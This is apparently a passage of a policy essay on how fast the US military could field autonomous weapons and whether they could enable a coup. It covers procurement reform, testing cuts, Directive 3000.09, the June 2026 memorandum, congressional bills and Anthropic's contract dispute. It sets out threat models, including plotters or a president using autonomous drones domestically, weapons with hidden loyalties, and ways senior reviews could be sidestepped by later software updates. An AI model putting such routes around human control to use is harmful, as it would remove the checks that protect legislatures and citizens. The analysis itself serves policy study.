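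The change most relevant to autonomous weapons came on 1 July 2026, when the Pentagon created a portfolio manager for unmanned systems who reports directly to the deputy secretary. According to Seapower Magazine's *Department of War Establishes Direct Reporting Portfolio Manager for Unmanned Systems* (2026), this official oversees all the services' drone programmes and their funding, as well as the Defense Innovation Unit, which works with commercial technology companies, and the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group. The Maritime Executive's *Pentagon Puts All Drone Programs Under One Office, Except Navy's MUSV* reported that one Navy programme for medium-sized uncrewed ships stayed outside the manager's control. The manager can direct the services to spend their money in a particular way, whereas the people running Replicator had to ask them to.

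The record of purchasing reform gives good reasons for doubt. The official history subtitled *An Elusive Goal* found that study after study had reached the same conclusions and led to "only minor improvements". GAO has listed weapons purchasing as a high-risk government activity since 1990. Between 2022 and 2024 it recommended that the Pentagon develop weapons in short cycles and revise them as users try them out, as successful companies do. The Pentagon has carried out almost none of those recommendations.

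The F-35 fighter is a poor precedent for centralization. A single office has run the programme for the Air Force, Navy and Marine Corps since 2001, yet the fighter ran more than a decade late and about $250 billion over its original cost.

The Pentagon had earlier created a fast track, the "middle tier" procedure, for programmes that it hoped to complete within five years. Between 2018 and 2025, 18 of the 40 programmes that GAO examined entered it with immature technology, and many of those 18 then failed to produce anything that troops could use. The F-15EX fighter entered with mature technology and reached full-rate production within five years. A faster procedure seems to help a good deal only when the engineering is already done.

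GAO's latest assessment, *Weapon Systems Acquisition* (3 December 2026, separate from its June report), compared the services' reform plans with the methods of leading companies. The plans gave more people a say in portfolio managers' decisions but did not fully allow those managers to make trade-offs between programmes. GAO attributed this partly to reluctance within the services and the difficulty of joining up requirements, budgets and purchasing, which had long been separate. The manager for unmanned systems has authority over the services and so may face less of this reluctance, but still depends on Congress for money.

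Early deliveries are encouraging for the reformers. In November 2026 the Pentagon said that the new manager's organization had supplied more than 25,000 systems that year to Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, for about $782 million. More than 24,000 of these were defences against drones, according to Newsroom America's *Pentagon Unit Delivers Over 25,000 Drones and Counter-Drone Systems to CENTCOM* (2026). The rest included over 1,300 attack drones and over 100 uncrewed vessels. Central Command alone therefore received more attack drones in a year than Replicator delivered to all commands in two years. But the new office had existed for only four months, so the deliveries probably owe much to programmes that it took over and to the war with Iran.

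The reforms also have drawbacks. The Pentagon lost about 8% of its civilian workforce in 2025, and the specialists who remain have more to do. Steckler worries that abolishing JCIDS without setting new minimum standards will leave companies unsure what to build and officials unsure what to buy. Cuts to testing staff have meant that weapons reach troops with undocumented shortcomings, according to a GAO review covered in *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (Scanlon, 2026).

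The loss of reviewers may matter as much to the argument about coups as the gain in speed, since any reviewer could have asked whose orders a weapon would obey. A single manager for nearly all drones could require safeguards against misuse in every contract, which would have been very hard to arrange across the separate services. But if the manager didn't require them, fewer officials could insist on them.

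### Whether expensive platforms predict the pace of cheap ones

GAO's averages cover major programmes, which are normally those expected to cost more than $1 billion to develop or more than $4.5 billion to procure. The $782 million package for Central Command would fall below both thresholds. THAAD has to hit a ballistic missile in flight, and the Fire Scout was a full-sized helicopter. We can therefore infer little from these timetables about how quickly an army could buy small drones, and even less about software.

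The Pentagon has adopted software quickly before. Project Maven began in 2017 as an effort to have AI pick out objects in drone video. Its algorithms went from training to use in live operations in less than a year, according to Kreps. Maven had senior support and, unlike Replicator, its own funding. It also needed no factories and fitted into work that intelligence analysts were already doing. That fit with existing work makes Maven limited evidence about autonomous weapons, because the analysts kept their jobs and other people still decided whether to fire.

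Soldiers sometimes skip the official process. In the 1990s they began using commercial GPS receivers before the armed forces had standard training or maintenance for them. Kreps describes similar behaviour with AI today, as units adapt commercial or open-source tools to their needs without going through formal purchasing. This kind of adoption could matter for weapons too, since new software or a change in the rules for using drones can make those already in service more autonomous.

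Small attack drones seem to fall between software and large platforms in how quickly armed forces can adopt them. The LUCAS, a cheap American copy of an Iranian drone, went from contract to combat in less than a year, and the Pentagon plans to buy about 60,000 small drones after the second round of its Drone Dominance competition, according to Harper (2026), in *Pentagon unveils top performers in latest 'Gauntlet' for Drone Dominance Program*. Replicator shows that small size and a simple design do not guarantee speed. Slow procurement is also a problem in Britain, where Luke Pollard, a defence minister, has called for cutting procurement times from six years to two, Ruzic reports.

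Premise 4 of the skeptics' argument, that armed forces take decades to field a new kind of weapon in quantity, is therefore too broad. The record supports the premise when a force must reorganize itself around autonomous weapons and learn to fight with them. For large, complicated machines, the record makes a delay of well over ten years plausible. It does not support the premise for software or for a stock of several thousand small drones, which a determined government could acquire in a few years.

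Skeptics can reasonably answer that small attack drones are poor substitutes for soldiers. Machines that could do the rest of a soldier's job would be new and complicated hardware, so their development would probably be closer to the slow pace of major programmes than to the quick pace of LUCAS. This assumes that the armed forces would have to develop such machines themselves. If companies were already selling capable robots for warehouses and building sites, the Pentagon could start with mature technology, as it did with the F-15EX, and a law now encourages it to buy commercial products.

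## Reliability and testing of autonomous weapons

The Pentagon would save years of development by buying a mature commercial robot, but it would still have to find out whether the robot works in combat. Commanders are unlikely to rely on weapons that often make mistakes, and showing that a weapon is reliable takes time. Skeptics can therefore cite reliability as one reason armed forces will adopt autonomy slowly. It is less clear that the need for reliability protects against coups, because plotters might have an easier task than an army and might tolerate some of the mistakes that worry an army.

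### What a machine has to do without a pilot

To attack without human help, a drone must navigate to the right area, detect and identify objects there, decide whether to attack one of them, and hit it. Pilots still do much of this for most drones. Because an enemy can jam the radio link between drone and pilot, armed forces have a strong reason to want drones that do more by themselves.

Jamming also blocks GPS, so an autonomous drone needs another way to navigate. It can compare its camera view with stored images of the ground. According to Steckler, this works best on aircraft that fly high enough to use satellite images. The small attack drones common in Ukraine fly low and have no equivalent images to compare against. Poor visibility and rapid changes on the ground also cause errors. The best systems combine several kinds of sensor, but each one adds weight and uses power that a small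 drone can't easily spare.

The same shortage of space and power causes the roughly 30% loss in object-detection performance on small onboard computers. That figure compares the models that fit on such computers with their laboratory versions. It isn't the share of targets a drone misses, which depends on the weather, the terrain and the enemy. Rain, dust and smoke hide targets, and people also try to fool detection systems. U.S. Marines once fooled an AI surveillance camera by hiding in cardboard boxes and pretending to be trees. In Ukraine, both sides use inflatable weapons and fake bunkers as decoys, as well as cloaks that hide body heat.

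Deciding whether to attack an object is harder than recognising it. A tank may be wrecked or belong to a friendly unit, and a person beside it may be a civilian. Current models recognise fixed categories of equipment and people reasonably well, but judging context requires models that can reason about what a camera shows. Steckler found that such models were still mostly confined to simulations and demonstrations in 2026. They run far too slowly on a drone's own computer to make decisions in battle.

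The clearest measured improvement is in drones' ability to reach a target. In *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a March 2025 study for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, Kateryna Bondar estimated that autonomous navigation raised drones' "target engagement success rate" from 10–20% to around 70–80%. She explained that the drones no longer needed constant manual control or a stable link (quoted in Breaking Defense, 2025). A person normally still decides what to attack, so the estimate is little evidence of whether a drone could choose its own targets well. Steckler adds that the strikes remain imprecise.

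In CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, published in mid-2026, Bondar and Matt Mande described target recognition and help with navigation as routine in Ukraine, but gave no newer success rate. They wrote that nobody had fielded a drone able to do the whole job itself, from planning a route to choosing how to strike. They thought Russia had come closest with its V2U drone, because Russia ignores ethical and legal limits that Western countries accept. But later in the paper they wrote that Russia was already fielding fully autonomous systems. They may mean that the V2U can attack without a person's help but does not yet do every step well.

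Faster onboard computers will probably ease several of these problems, but the lack of suitable training data may be harder to overcome. Waymo, the driverless-taxi company, has more than 500,000 hours of driving data from the places where it expects its cars to work, and the cars still need remote staff to guide them through difficult situations. No army has comparable data for a battlefield where it has not yet fought. Steckler reports that in 2024 the manager of a U.S. Army project to supply trustworthy AI complained that the Army's data was scattered and unlabelled. More data can also create new faults. When researchers trained driverless vehicles on records of crashes, the vehicles learned to swerve so violently that they crashed more often.

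### Why trained systems are difficult to test

Armed forces have trusted automatic air-defence systems such as Aegis and Patriot for decades. These systems follow fixed if-then rules, so engineers can work out afterwards why one fired, but even they have caused tragic accidents.

Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that wants Congress to require human involvement in lethal decisions, argued in April 2026 that machine-learning systems are much harder to check than software with hand-written rules. Engineers train these systems on examples, so there are no written rules that anyone could read to see what a system will do in unfamiliar conditions. A model trained on overhead images of Houston, for example, would perform badly over Russia or Germany because the landscape looks different. It would give its wrong answers with just as much confidence, so its operators would have no warning.

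A successful test of a trained weapon therefore proves less than one of an older weapon. Testers who try the weapon in a desert learn how it behaves there, but they would have to test it again for a forest or a city, and probably after each significant software change. They would also have to imagine what an enemy might do to confuse it.

### How much testing slows adoption

U.S. law describes operational testing as a field test "under realistic combat conditions" to find out whether a weapon is effective and suitable for typical military users. An independent Pentagon office, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, oversees these tests. Members of the armed services committees wrote in a letter to Hegseth, published by Senator Warren's office (2026), that Congress created the office in 1983 after M16 rifles malfunctioned in Vietnam and an anti-aircraft gun called the Sergeant York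 failed its tests.

According to the Project On Government Oversight's fact sheet *Cuts to DOT&E Weapons Testing Put Troops at Risk*, the Pentagon's testing office (DOT&E) must oversee operational testing of every programme above certain cost thresholds, and of any others that its director or the defence secretary designates. An order for cheap drones may fall below the thresholds, so this requirement probably delays adoption least for the weapons that an army can buy fastest.

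Testing accounts for a large part of the cost of developing major weapons. Steckler's figure of 21% for fixed-wing aircraft comes from RAND, a research organisation, which in 2004 put the average for guided weapons at about 15%. These figures measure money, not time, and they are old, but RAND found no clear trend in testing costs over the previous 20 to 30 years. Simulation and better methods had made individual tests cheaper, but weapons had become more complicated and needed more testing. Almost everyone RAND consulted was already worried about testing software-heavy weapons, and modern machine learning has since made the problem worse.

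Skeptics can also cite the RAND study against the idea that the Pentagon could simply buy finished robots from companies. The Pentagon had tried relying on civilian tests and certificates for aircraft it bought ready-made, with disappointing results. Federal Aviation Administration approval did not show that an aircraft met most military requirements. A robot that is dependable in a warehouse would presumably need military trials too.

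Managers are often tempted to cut testing, though they may regret it later, because most of the spending on it comes late in a programme, when other work has already run over budget. The Switchblade drone, for example, performed poorly against jamming in Ukraine, which Steckler attributes to limited early testing. Ukraine now approves some uncrewed systems in as little as two weeks, but these are mostly cheap machines with human operators, and soldiers can abandon a bad one without losing much.

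### The cuts of May 2025

In May 2025 Hegseth ordered the testing office to cut its staff by nearly 74% and its budget by almost 80%. He considered some of its work redundant and not required by law, and expected to save $300 million a year, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026).

Accounts of the staff cut differ because they count staff differently. Defense One's *Hegseth halves staff of Pentagon’s testing-oversight office* (2025) reported a fall from 94 employees to 30 civilians and 15 service members. GAO counted authorized civilian posts, including vacant ones, which fell from 126 to 30. By January 2026 the number had risen to 45, according to GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026).

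The number of programmes the office oversees also fell, from 265 in 2024 to 173 in 2025, partly because the Pentagon had cancelled or merged some of them. GAO found that the reorganization streamlined some processes, but that the remaining staff had more work than they could handle and sometimes lacked the expertise to judge a weapon. They lacked expertise in electronic warfare, for example, which is a serious gap if the office has to judge drones that are supposed to keep working under jamming. The staff also lost access to test data for about two months because the order had stopped work on a support contract.

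Oversight is even thinner for the "middle tier" fast track. Scanlon reported that in February 2026 the office's oversight list included only 15 of roughly 110 such efforts, although the office had received $10.6 million in fiscal year 2024 to watch more of them. Some of its staff told GAO they worried that the services could use the fast track to avoid certain tests. Congress has since required the defence secretary to request enough money for the office to fulfil its legal duties. In their August 2026 letter, the members of Congress complained that the Pentagon was not meeting this requirement and had removed the office's public annual reports from its website.

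The cuts to the Pentagon's testing office will not necessarily speed up adoption. Former officials quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD's Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of 'Honest Broker'* said the cuts could accelerate fielding but risk the loss of independent oversight. The services still run their own tests, and other former officials told Defense One that the office's second opinions might get worse without making weapons less safe. Steckler, however, warns that gutting the Pentagon's testing capacity could discourage adoption, because soldiers use weapons they trust. Both effects could occur, in which case weapons would reach units sooner but then go unused for longer.

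Testing offers only weak protection against secret loyalties, because the office reports on whether a weapon is effective, suitable, survivable and lethal, not on whom it obeys. Experts with the time and access to study a weapon closely might still notice something odd, but the cuts have made such close study less likely.

### What makes officers trust AI

Lushenko (2026) tried to measure what makes officers trust military AI in *AI, trust, and the war room*. In October 2023 he surveyed senior officers at the U.S. Army and Naval War Colleges, whose students include the armed forces' future generals and admirals. Each officer read nine descriptions of a new AI technology in a large war. The descriptions varied at random in nine respects, including the technology's purpose, accuracy and autonomy and the number of civilians killed. The officers rated their trust from 1 to 5, which Lushenko rescaled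 to 0 to 1. According to his Modern War Institute article *Trust but Verify*, nearly 100 officers gave usable answers, for a total of more than 800 ratings.

The officers' average trust was 0.59 for fully autonomous systems and 0.68 for systems that shared control with a person. Combining full autonomy with lethal strikes reduced trust by 0.12. Greater accuracy raised trust from 0.59 to 0.70. Civilian deaths had the largest effect, and trust fell to 0.47 when they were highest. The officers trusted AI more under international or American regulation than under none. Adoption of the same technology by China or Russia had no clear effect on trust.

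Skeptics can cite these results, but the gap between full autonomy and shared control is only about a third of a point on the original five-point scale. The average rating for fully autonomous systems was slightly above the middle of the scale, although one officer wrote "I will never fully trust AI". The officers were a convenience sample and judged hypothetical weapons more than two years before the war with Iran.

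Younger officers may be easier to convince. In November 2023 Lushenko extended the survey to nearly 500 officer cadets. Modern War Institute reported that the cadets trusted AI more than their future commanders did and were more willing to work with inaccurate systems, particularly those that contributed most to the mission. If they keep these attitudes, distrust will slow adoption less as they rise through the ranks.

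### Whether plotters need weapons as reliable as an army's

Distrust among ordinary officers can slow an army's adoption of autonomous weapons, but it may not stop a coup, because plotters need only recruit people willing to take the risk. Plotters would still have good reasons to worry about reliability. An army whose drones fail can often withdraw and try something else. A Ukrainian soldier told Steckler, "If something goes bad, we simply stop using it." Plotters usually get one attempt, and several things have to go right at about the same time. If a plan depends on five tasks, and machines succeed at each one 90% of the time regardless of what happens with the others, the whole plan works only 59% of the time.

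Other soldiers would also see the failures. If Singh is right that officers join the side they expect to win, a machine that broke down or fired at the wrong people would give undecided commanders a reason to expect the coup to fail. Telling friend from enemy would also be harder than in most wars. A model can learn what a foreign tank looks like, but in a coup both sides may wear the same uniforms and drive the same vehicles, and a unit's side may depend on an order it accepted an hour earlier.

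Critics can reply that plotters who surprised a capital would face few of the decoys and little of the jamming that hamper autonomous weapons on a battlefield. Training data is also easier to collect at home than in a country where the army has never fought. Where radio links work, a machine can use larger computers elsewhere, so the 30% loss in object detection matters less. These advantages might not last, because loyal units may have jammers, and a machine that needed a radio link would be as vulnerable to them as a remotely operated drone.

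Plotters might also accept errors that an army would not. Officials want to know that an autonomous weapon will hit its target, avoid undue risk to civilians, operate safely near friendly forces and comply with the law of war. Plotters who were ready to fire on a crowd could drop most of these requirements. In Lushenko's survey, civilian deaths reduced officers' trust more than anything else, but such plotters would have little reason to share that concern. Russia's progress with the V2U suggests that lower standards allow earlier use. If the plotters only needed to threaten force, they might succeed as long as others believed the weapons worked.

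However, low standards could lose plotters the support they need. A machine that killed soldiers by mistake could turn commanders who would have stood aside into opponents. Plotters can probably tolerate more harm to civilians than an army can, but they can't tolerate many failures that make other soldiers resist.

How long unreliability would delay a coup also depends on who has tested the weapons. If a head of state misuses weapons that the army already relies on, the army has done most of the testing, and unreliability delays the coup only for as long as it delays the army's adoption of them. Even then, tests in open country may be a poor guide to how a weapon behaves in a city. A company that secretly built its own force might know from commercial work that its robots move and cooperate well, but it could hardly hold realistic military trials without somebody noticing.

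Leaders already in office are best placed to solve these problems. They could deploy the machines legally, perhaps to guard buildings or patrol a border, and have engineers correct the faults over several years before using them against opponents. Unreliability is therefore a much stronger reason to doubt that a sudden coup would succeed than to doubt that a gradual executive coup would.

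## Rules requiring human judgment: Directive 3000.09 and its limits

American officials who want to field autonomous weapons legally must follow Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon policy that distinguishes autonomous weapons from semi-autonomous ones. The directive probably slows adoption somewhat, so skeptics of near-term AI-enabled coups can cite it as support. But officials wrote it to stop weapons from attacking the wrong targets in war, and it offers much less protection against someone who misuses a weapon that works properly.

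Deputy Defence Secretary Ash Carter signed the first version of the directive in November 2012. Kathleen Hicks, who later held the same post, approved the current one in January 2023. According to Breaking Defense, the update expanded the text from 15 pages to 24 and added a flow chart and an advisory working group, but imposed no major new limits on autonomous weapons.

### What "appropriate" human judgment means

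The central rule of Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), is that weapons must be designed to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force."

The directive does not define "appropriate". According to Just Security, American diplomats told the United Nations in 2016 that the vagueness was deliberate, because the right level of judgment depends on where the weapon operates. The standard does not require anyone to control a weapon continuously or approve every target. A commander could presumably meet it by deciding where to send a weapon, for how long and against what, as long as the weapon keeps to those limits. A weapon that can't keep to them must break off the attack or ask an operator for instructions.

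Pentagon officials sometimes describe the directive as stricter than it is. In June 2026 one of them said that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop" when the military uses autonomous capabilities, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. The directive doesn't require this, and it sets out a procedure for approving weapons that can attack without further human action. The official may have been describing what the armed forces do in practice. As of July 2026, Just Security knew of no reports that the United States had deployed a fully autonomous offensive weapon, although the Pentagon had not directly denied doing so.

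One commander's considered decision would satisfy even a strict requirement for human judgment, without anyone else's consent. A president who ordered a thousand drones to surround the Capitol would be exercising human judgment. Coups are difficult because many soldiers have to go along with them, and the directive does nothing to preserve that difficulty.

### Two reviews and four senior officials

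Most autonomous weapons need approval from three senior Pentagon officials before formal development begins and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's second-highest military officer, are two of the three at both stages. The third is the under secretary for research and engineering before development and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment before fielding.

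Formal development begins only after early research and preliminary design, so engineers can do a good deal of work before it needs senior approval. Fielding means operational use, which excludes tests, exercises and experiments. A unit could therefore train with a few autonomous prototypes before the second review.

Before development, the officials must verify that the design leaves room for human judgment, accounts for risks to people and objects that aren't targets, and guards against tampering and hacking. They also need a preliminary legal review and a testing plan. Before fielding, they must verify that tests have shown how the weapon performs in realistic conditions, that operators have adequate training, and that there are clear procedures for switching its functions off. Engineers must also have shown that they can reprogram the weapon quickly enough to correct unexpected behaviour.

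None of these criteria concerns the number of weapons, so once the officials have approved a type of drone, the Army can buy ten thousand instead of a hundred without another senior review. It needs a new review if it substantially changes the drone's algorithms, missions, targets or operating environment.

Four groups of weapons are exempt from senior review:

| Exempt weapons | Main conditions | Example |
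|---|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous weapons | The military does not intend the weapon to work autonomously in any mode | The Switchblade 600, when an operator chooses the target |
| Supervised defence of bases with people in them, or of crewed vehicles and ships | The weapon fires only at equipment, to stop attacks that are very fast or involve many weapons at once | The automatic modes of Patriot batteries and Aegis warships |
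| Supervised defence of uncrewed vehicles and vessels | The weapon fires only at equipment | A gun on an uncrewed boat that shoots down incoming drones |
| Non-lethal, non-kinetic weapons | The weapon acts only against equipment | A jammer that disables drones |

The exemption for defending bases and crewed ships covers automated weapons that armed forces have relied on for decades. These weapons would be poor tools for a coup. A battery that shoots down missiles can't occupy a broadcaster's offices, though it might keep aircraft loyal to the government away from the capital.

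Exempt weapons still have to satisfy the human-judgment standard and go through testing and legal review. The Pentagon's purchasing rules must also require someone to document why a weapon is exempt, before development and again before fielding.

The exemption for semi-autonomous weapons is probably the most important one for the argument about coups, because it depends on how the military intends to use a weapon. Users' rules may be all that keeps a weapon semi-autonomous, as with the Altius drone. The directive requires a senior review for any weapon with an autonomous mode. But if a drone lacks such a mode and could gain one through a software update, the armed forces could buy thousands before any senior official had to consider what the drones might do without operators. The update would need a review, but troops would already have the drones by then.

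### One drone through the flow chart

Suppose the Army wants a drone that flies to a ten-kilometre square, searches it for armoured vehicles and attacks any that it recognizes. The soldier who launches the drone cannot then approve or cancel an attack.

The directive's flow chart has five questions. A "yes" to any of the first four would let the Army proceed under ordinary purchasing rules without a new senior review, and the fifth is whether that review ended in approval. The first question is whether an earlier approval covers the weapon or the Army intends to use it only as a semi-autonomous one. The answer is "no", because nobody has approved this drone before and its operator does not select its targets. An instruction to attack "any armoured vehicle" is far too broad to count as selecting a specific target group. The next three questions cover the other exemptions, and the answer to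 each is also "no", because the drone carries explosives and isn't defending a base, a crewed ship or an uncrewed vehicle.

The Army must therefore send its request to the under secretary for policy's staff. The working group helps the three officials consider it. The officials would probably want to know what the drone does if a friendly vehicle or a farmer's tractor enters the square, and whether it stops searching when its time runs out. If they refuse, the chart ends with the instruction "Do not develop or field the system." If they agree, the Army can develop and test the drone, but it needs a second approval before soldiers use it in operations.

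Fairly small changes would make the process much shorter. If the Army added a radio link, required an operator to choose each target vehicle and removed the autonomous mode, the drone would become semi-autonomous and need no senior review. But if engineers later modified the autonomous version to attack people, the new targets would probably be different enough to require both reviews again.

Now suppose that officials approve the drone for a war abroad, and a president later orders a commander to use it against army units defending Congress. The commander would have grounds to refuse, because the directive requires commanders to use weapons only in ways consistent with their testing and approval, and here both the environment and the targets would be different. But if he obeyed, nothing in the directive would stop the drone from carrying out the attack. Engineers might have to retrain it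 to recognize American vehicles. The directive requires that they be able to reprogram weapons quickly, a rule meant for correcting faults that would also make this retraining easier for plotters.

### Machines outside the directive, and the waiver

The directive does not apply to cyber capabilities, unarmed platforms, mines, unguided munitions or munitions that an operator steers manually. It also leaves out unexploded ordnance and any system that is not a weapon.

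Some of these exclusions, such as those for cyber tools and unarmed robots, would matter in a coup. Plotters could use cyber tools to disable loyal units' communications. They could use unarmed robots to carry supplies, watch crowds or block a road, which would reduce the number of soldiers they had to recruit even if people still carried the guns.

The exclusion for systems that aren't weapons has drawn the most criticism. CSIS argued in mid-2026 that people still apply the Pentagon's definition to drones and missiles, while decisions about what to strike are increasingly made in the software that directs them. Bondar and Mande proposed treating that software as an autonomous weapon once it can select and engage targets without an operator. A House subcommittee is also interested in controls on software for "operational planning, target development, weaponeering, or engagement recommendation",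 according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. "Weaponeering" means working out which weapon to use against a target, and how many. Either change would cover some of the software that could direct an automated force, although both proposals are about war.

The directive also binds only the Department of Defense. It would not apply if a president gave armed robots to a civilian law-enforcement agency, or if a company secretly built its own force, a scenario that Davidson and his colleagues describe.

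The deputy defence secretary can also waive the senior reviews in cases of "urgent military need", at the request of any of the four officials who take part in them. The one-sentence waiver provision does not define urgent need or set a time limit. A waiver covers the reviews and their criteria, but not the human-judgment standard or the general testing requirements. An autonomous weapon could therefore go forward with the agreement of two senior officials, instead of three at each stage.

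### The revision ordered in June 2026

President Trump ordered a new version of the directive on 5 June 2026, in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). The memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, and called for annual reviews after that. CSIS noted that the directive had never had a fixed revision schedule before.

No revised directive had appeared by early December, three months after the deadline, so the 2023 text is still the latest public version. The Pentagon may have completed a revision without releasing it.

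In the memorandum, the president tells agencies to eliminate "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" while keeping AI reliable and controllable. The president also calls for the revised directive to ensure that the Pentagon adopts AI systems that "respect the chain of command". This requirement comes closer to addressing whose orders a machine should obey than anything in the 2023 text.

The memorandum defines the chain of command as the succession of people who exercise authority "to accomplish a lawful objective". Pentagon lawyers could use that definition to argue that a machine should refuse a plainly illegal order. They could also conclude that it should obey any order from the commander in chief, because he is at the top of the chain. The memorandum does not specify who should decide whether an objective is lawful if the president disagrees with Congress or the courts.

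Nguyen and Horowitz point out in *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* that Trump's memorandum also keeps accountability for military AI within the chain of command instead of giving it to outside regulators. Internal accountability can work well against a careless officer, but it is much less reassuring when the danger is the person at the top of the chain.

In a letter to Hegseth a week after the memorandum, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) worried that a hurried revision would weaken safeguards, and that foreign adversaries might deliberately cause accidents with American weapons to turn allies against hosting American forces. His six questions covered friendly fire, harm to civilians in host countries and similar risks, but not the use of these weapons at home. Horowitz, who worked on the 2023 version at the Pentagon, was less worried. He told NOTUS that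 he trusted the armed forces to insist on reliable weapons. That is a reasonable answer to fears about accidents, but reliability would also make the weapons more useful to coup plotters.

### What Congress has tried to do

The president could order this revision without asking Congress because the directive is only departmental policy. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), the campaign group that wants human involvement in lethal decisions, warned the armed services committees in its *NDAA Letter to SASC and HASC AI and Autonomous Weapons* (2026) that officials can rewrite the directive at any time without a vote in Congress. According to Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI*, the memorandum that ordered the revision also cancelled President Biden's national security memorandum on AI, which was less than two years old.

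In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee voted to put much of the directive into law. Its draft of the annual defence policy bill would make the existing review process a legal requirement, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The draft would also require autonomous weapons to:

- allow human operators to supervise them and to stop an attack;
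- have a fail-safe way for people to take manual control;
- keep records of the data and logic behind each choice of target.

It would set up a repository for failures and near misses, and forbid using AI to decide to launch a nuclear weapon. NOTUS reports that the Pentagon would also have to report incidents and share details of its safety tests with Congress.

The committee urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of autonomous weapons, so the draft is not hostile to them. Small Wars Journal (2026) described the provisions as an amendment by Senator Mark Kelly that would effectively override Trump's order by keeping humans in decisions to kill. That description probably overstates the provisions' effect, because operators would have to be able to intervene but would not necessarily have to approve each attack. NOTUS also found that the draft did not explain what appropriate human judgment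 would look like.

Even so, the bill would be a better barrier to an executive coup than the directive. A president could no longer abolish the reviews with a memorandum, and would have to persuade Congress or openly break the law. Records of how weapons chose their targets could become evidence at a trial, which might deter some of the people whose help a leader still needed. Reports to Congress would also inform people the president can't dismiss. But the bill relies on the Pentagon's testing office, and the Pentagon's latest budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds, according to the Arms Control Association. The bill's protections against domestic surveillance are also less specific than those in other Democratic senators' bills.

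Five senators introduced military AI bills in May and June 2026, according to Just Security. Senator Adam Schiff's Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act would give a human commander the final say over what an autonomous weapon does. It would also protect whistleblowers, according to Gizmodo's *Democrats Want a Military AI Restriction Law Following Anthropic’s Pentagon Fallout*. That protection might be especially useful against a coup in preparation, since an engineer who noticed that a weapon obeyed only one person could report it more safely. Senator Elissa Slotkin had proposed banning three military uses of AI, including the launch of nuclear weapons, according to her office's *AI Guardrails Act 1 Pager* (2026).

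ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) goes further than the committee by proposing that weapons operate semi-autonomously by default, with full autonomy as an exception for particular missions. Companies would also have to show that they meet certain standards, including human oversight, before they could win a contract. ARI reasons that once a system is in service, its design has largely fixed how well people can oversee it. By then, the design has also largely fixed the system's loyalties.

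Congress does not appear to have passed the defence bill by early December. On 22 October the Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* was still urging legislators to include strong limits. Until a bill passes, the Senate committee's provisions have no legal force.

### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

A company that supplies military AI can also limit its use by contract. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, tried to keep two such limits in its agreement with the Pentagon, one on fully autonomous weapons and one on mass surveillance of Americans.

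On 9 January 2026 Hegseth instructed the Pentagon to make AI suppliers accept "any lawful use" of their models. When Anthropic rejected contract changes that would have removed its two limits on use, the Pentagon took what the Arms Control Association calls "unprecedented coercive actions" against the company in February and March. The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which The Next Web's *Trump signs memo putting ‘most advanced AI’ into military hands* describes as blacklisting.

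In August a federal court in California found that one designation of Anthropic was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation made under a different law. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear that case, as The Next Web reported in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*. The appeals ruling still stood in mid-November, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*, by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer.

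Trump's June memorandum would prevent similar disputes by reducing suppliers' power. It tells agencies to ensure that no company can block, disable or degrade an AI system that American forces depend on, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. Agencies must also, as far as the law allows, end contracts with companies that repeatedly violate the memorandum's policies. They can grant exceptions for up to a year.

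These rules lower the risk of a coup in one way and raise it in another. If a company can't secretly alter a system after delivery, its executives have fewer opportunities to take control of the army's machines. The appeals court's majority accepted a related argument, that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. However, the same rules would stop a company from switching off its AI if a president used it against the constitution. Soldiers can refuse an order even when a contract lets the army use their equipment for any lawful purpose, but an AI system can refuse only if its developer has given it that ability, which the Pentagon may regard as a defect.

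"Any lawful use" also depends on who interprets the law. A president attempting to seize unchecked power would probably claim to be acting legally, as Yoon did when he declared martial law in South Korea. If the Pentagon's lawyers agreed, the phrase would not protect anyone while the attempt was under way. Violations of a specific ban in the contract would at least be easier to recognize. But letting a private company decide when the armed forces may use their weapons is also dangerous, especially if the company itself is planning a coup. The problem would be smaller if Congress set the limits, because neither the president nor the supplier could then change them alone.

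### The United Nations begins to draft rules

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons at the United Nations since 2013, under a treaty on conventional weapons. In 2023 the UN's *New Agenda for Peace* set 2026 as the target for a binding ban on fully autonomous weapons, but governments missed that target. Just Security attributes the slow progress partly to disagreement over how to define the weapons.

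On 21 November 2026, governments meeting in Geneva finally agreed to start developing rules for autonomous weapons, according to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty*. Experts have two years to produce a text, and governments have not decided whether it will be legally binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a non-binding agreement. Russia also resisted binding rules.

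The decision will therefore do little to slow adoption before late 2028, and may do little afterwards if the states with the most advanced weapons don't accept the result. Rules for war also might not cover a government that uses autonomous weapons against its own legislators or protesters. A binding ban on certain weapons could still help, because it might stop armies from acquiring them. But a requirement for human control, like the American directive, would still allow one person to control a large force.

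### Whether the directive would hinder a coup

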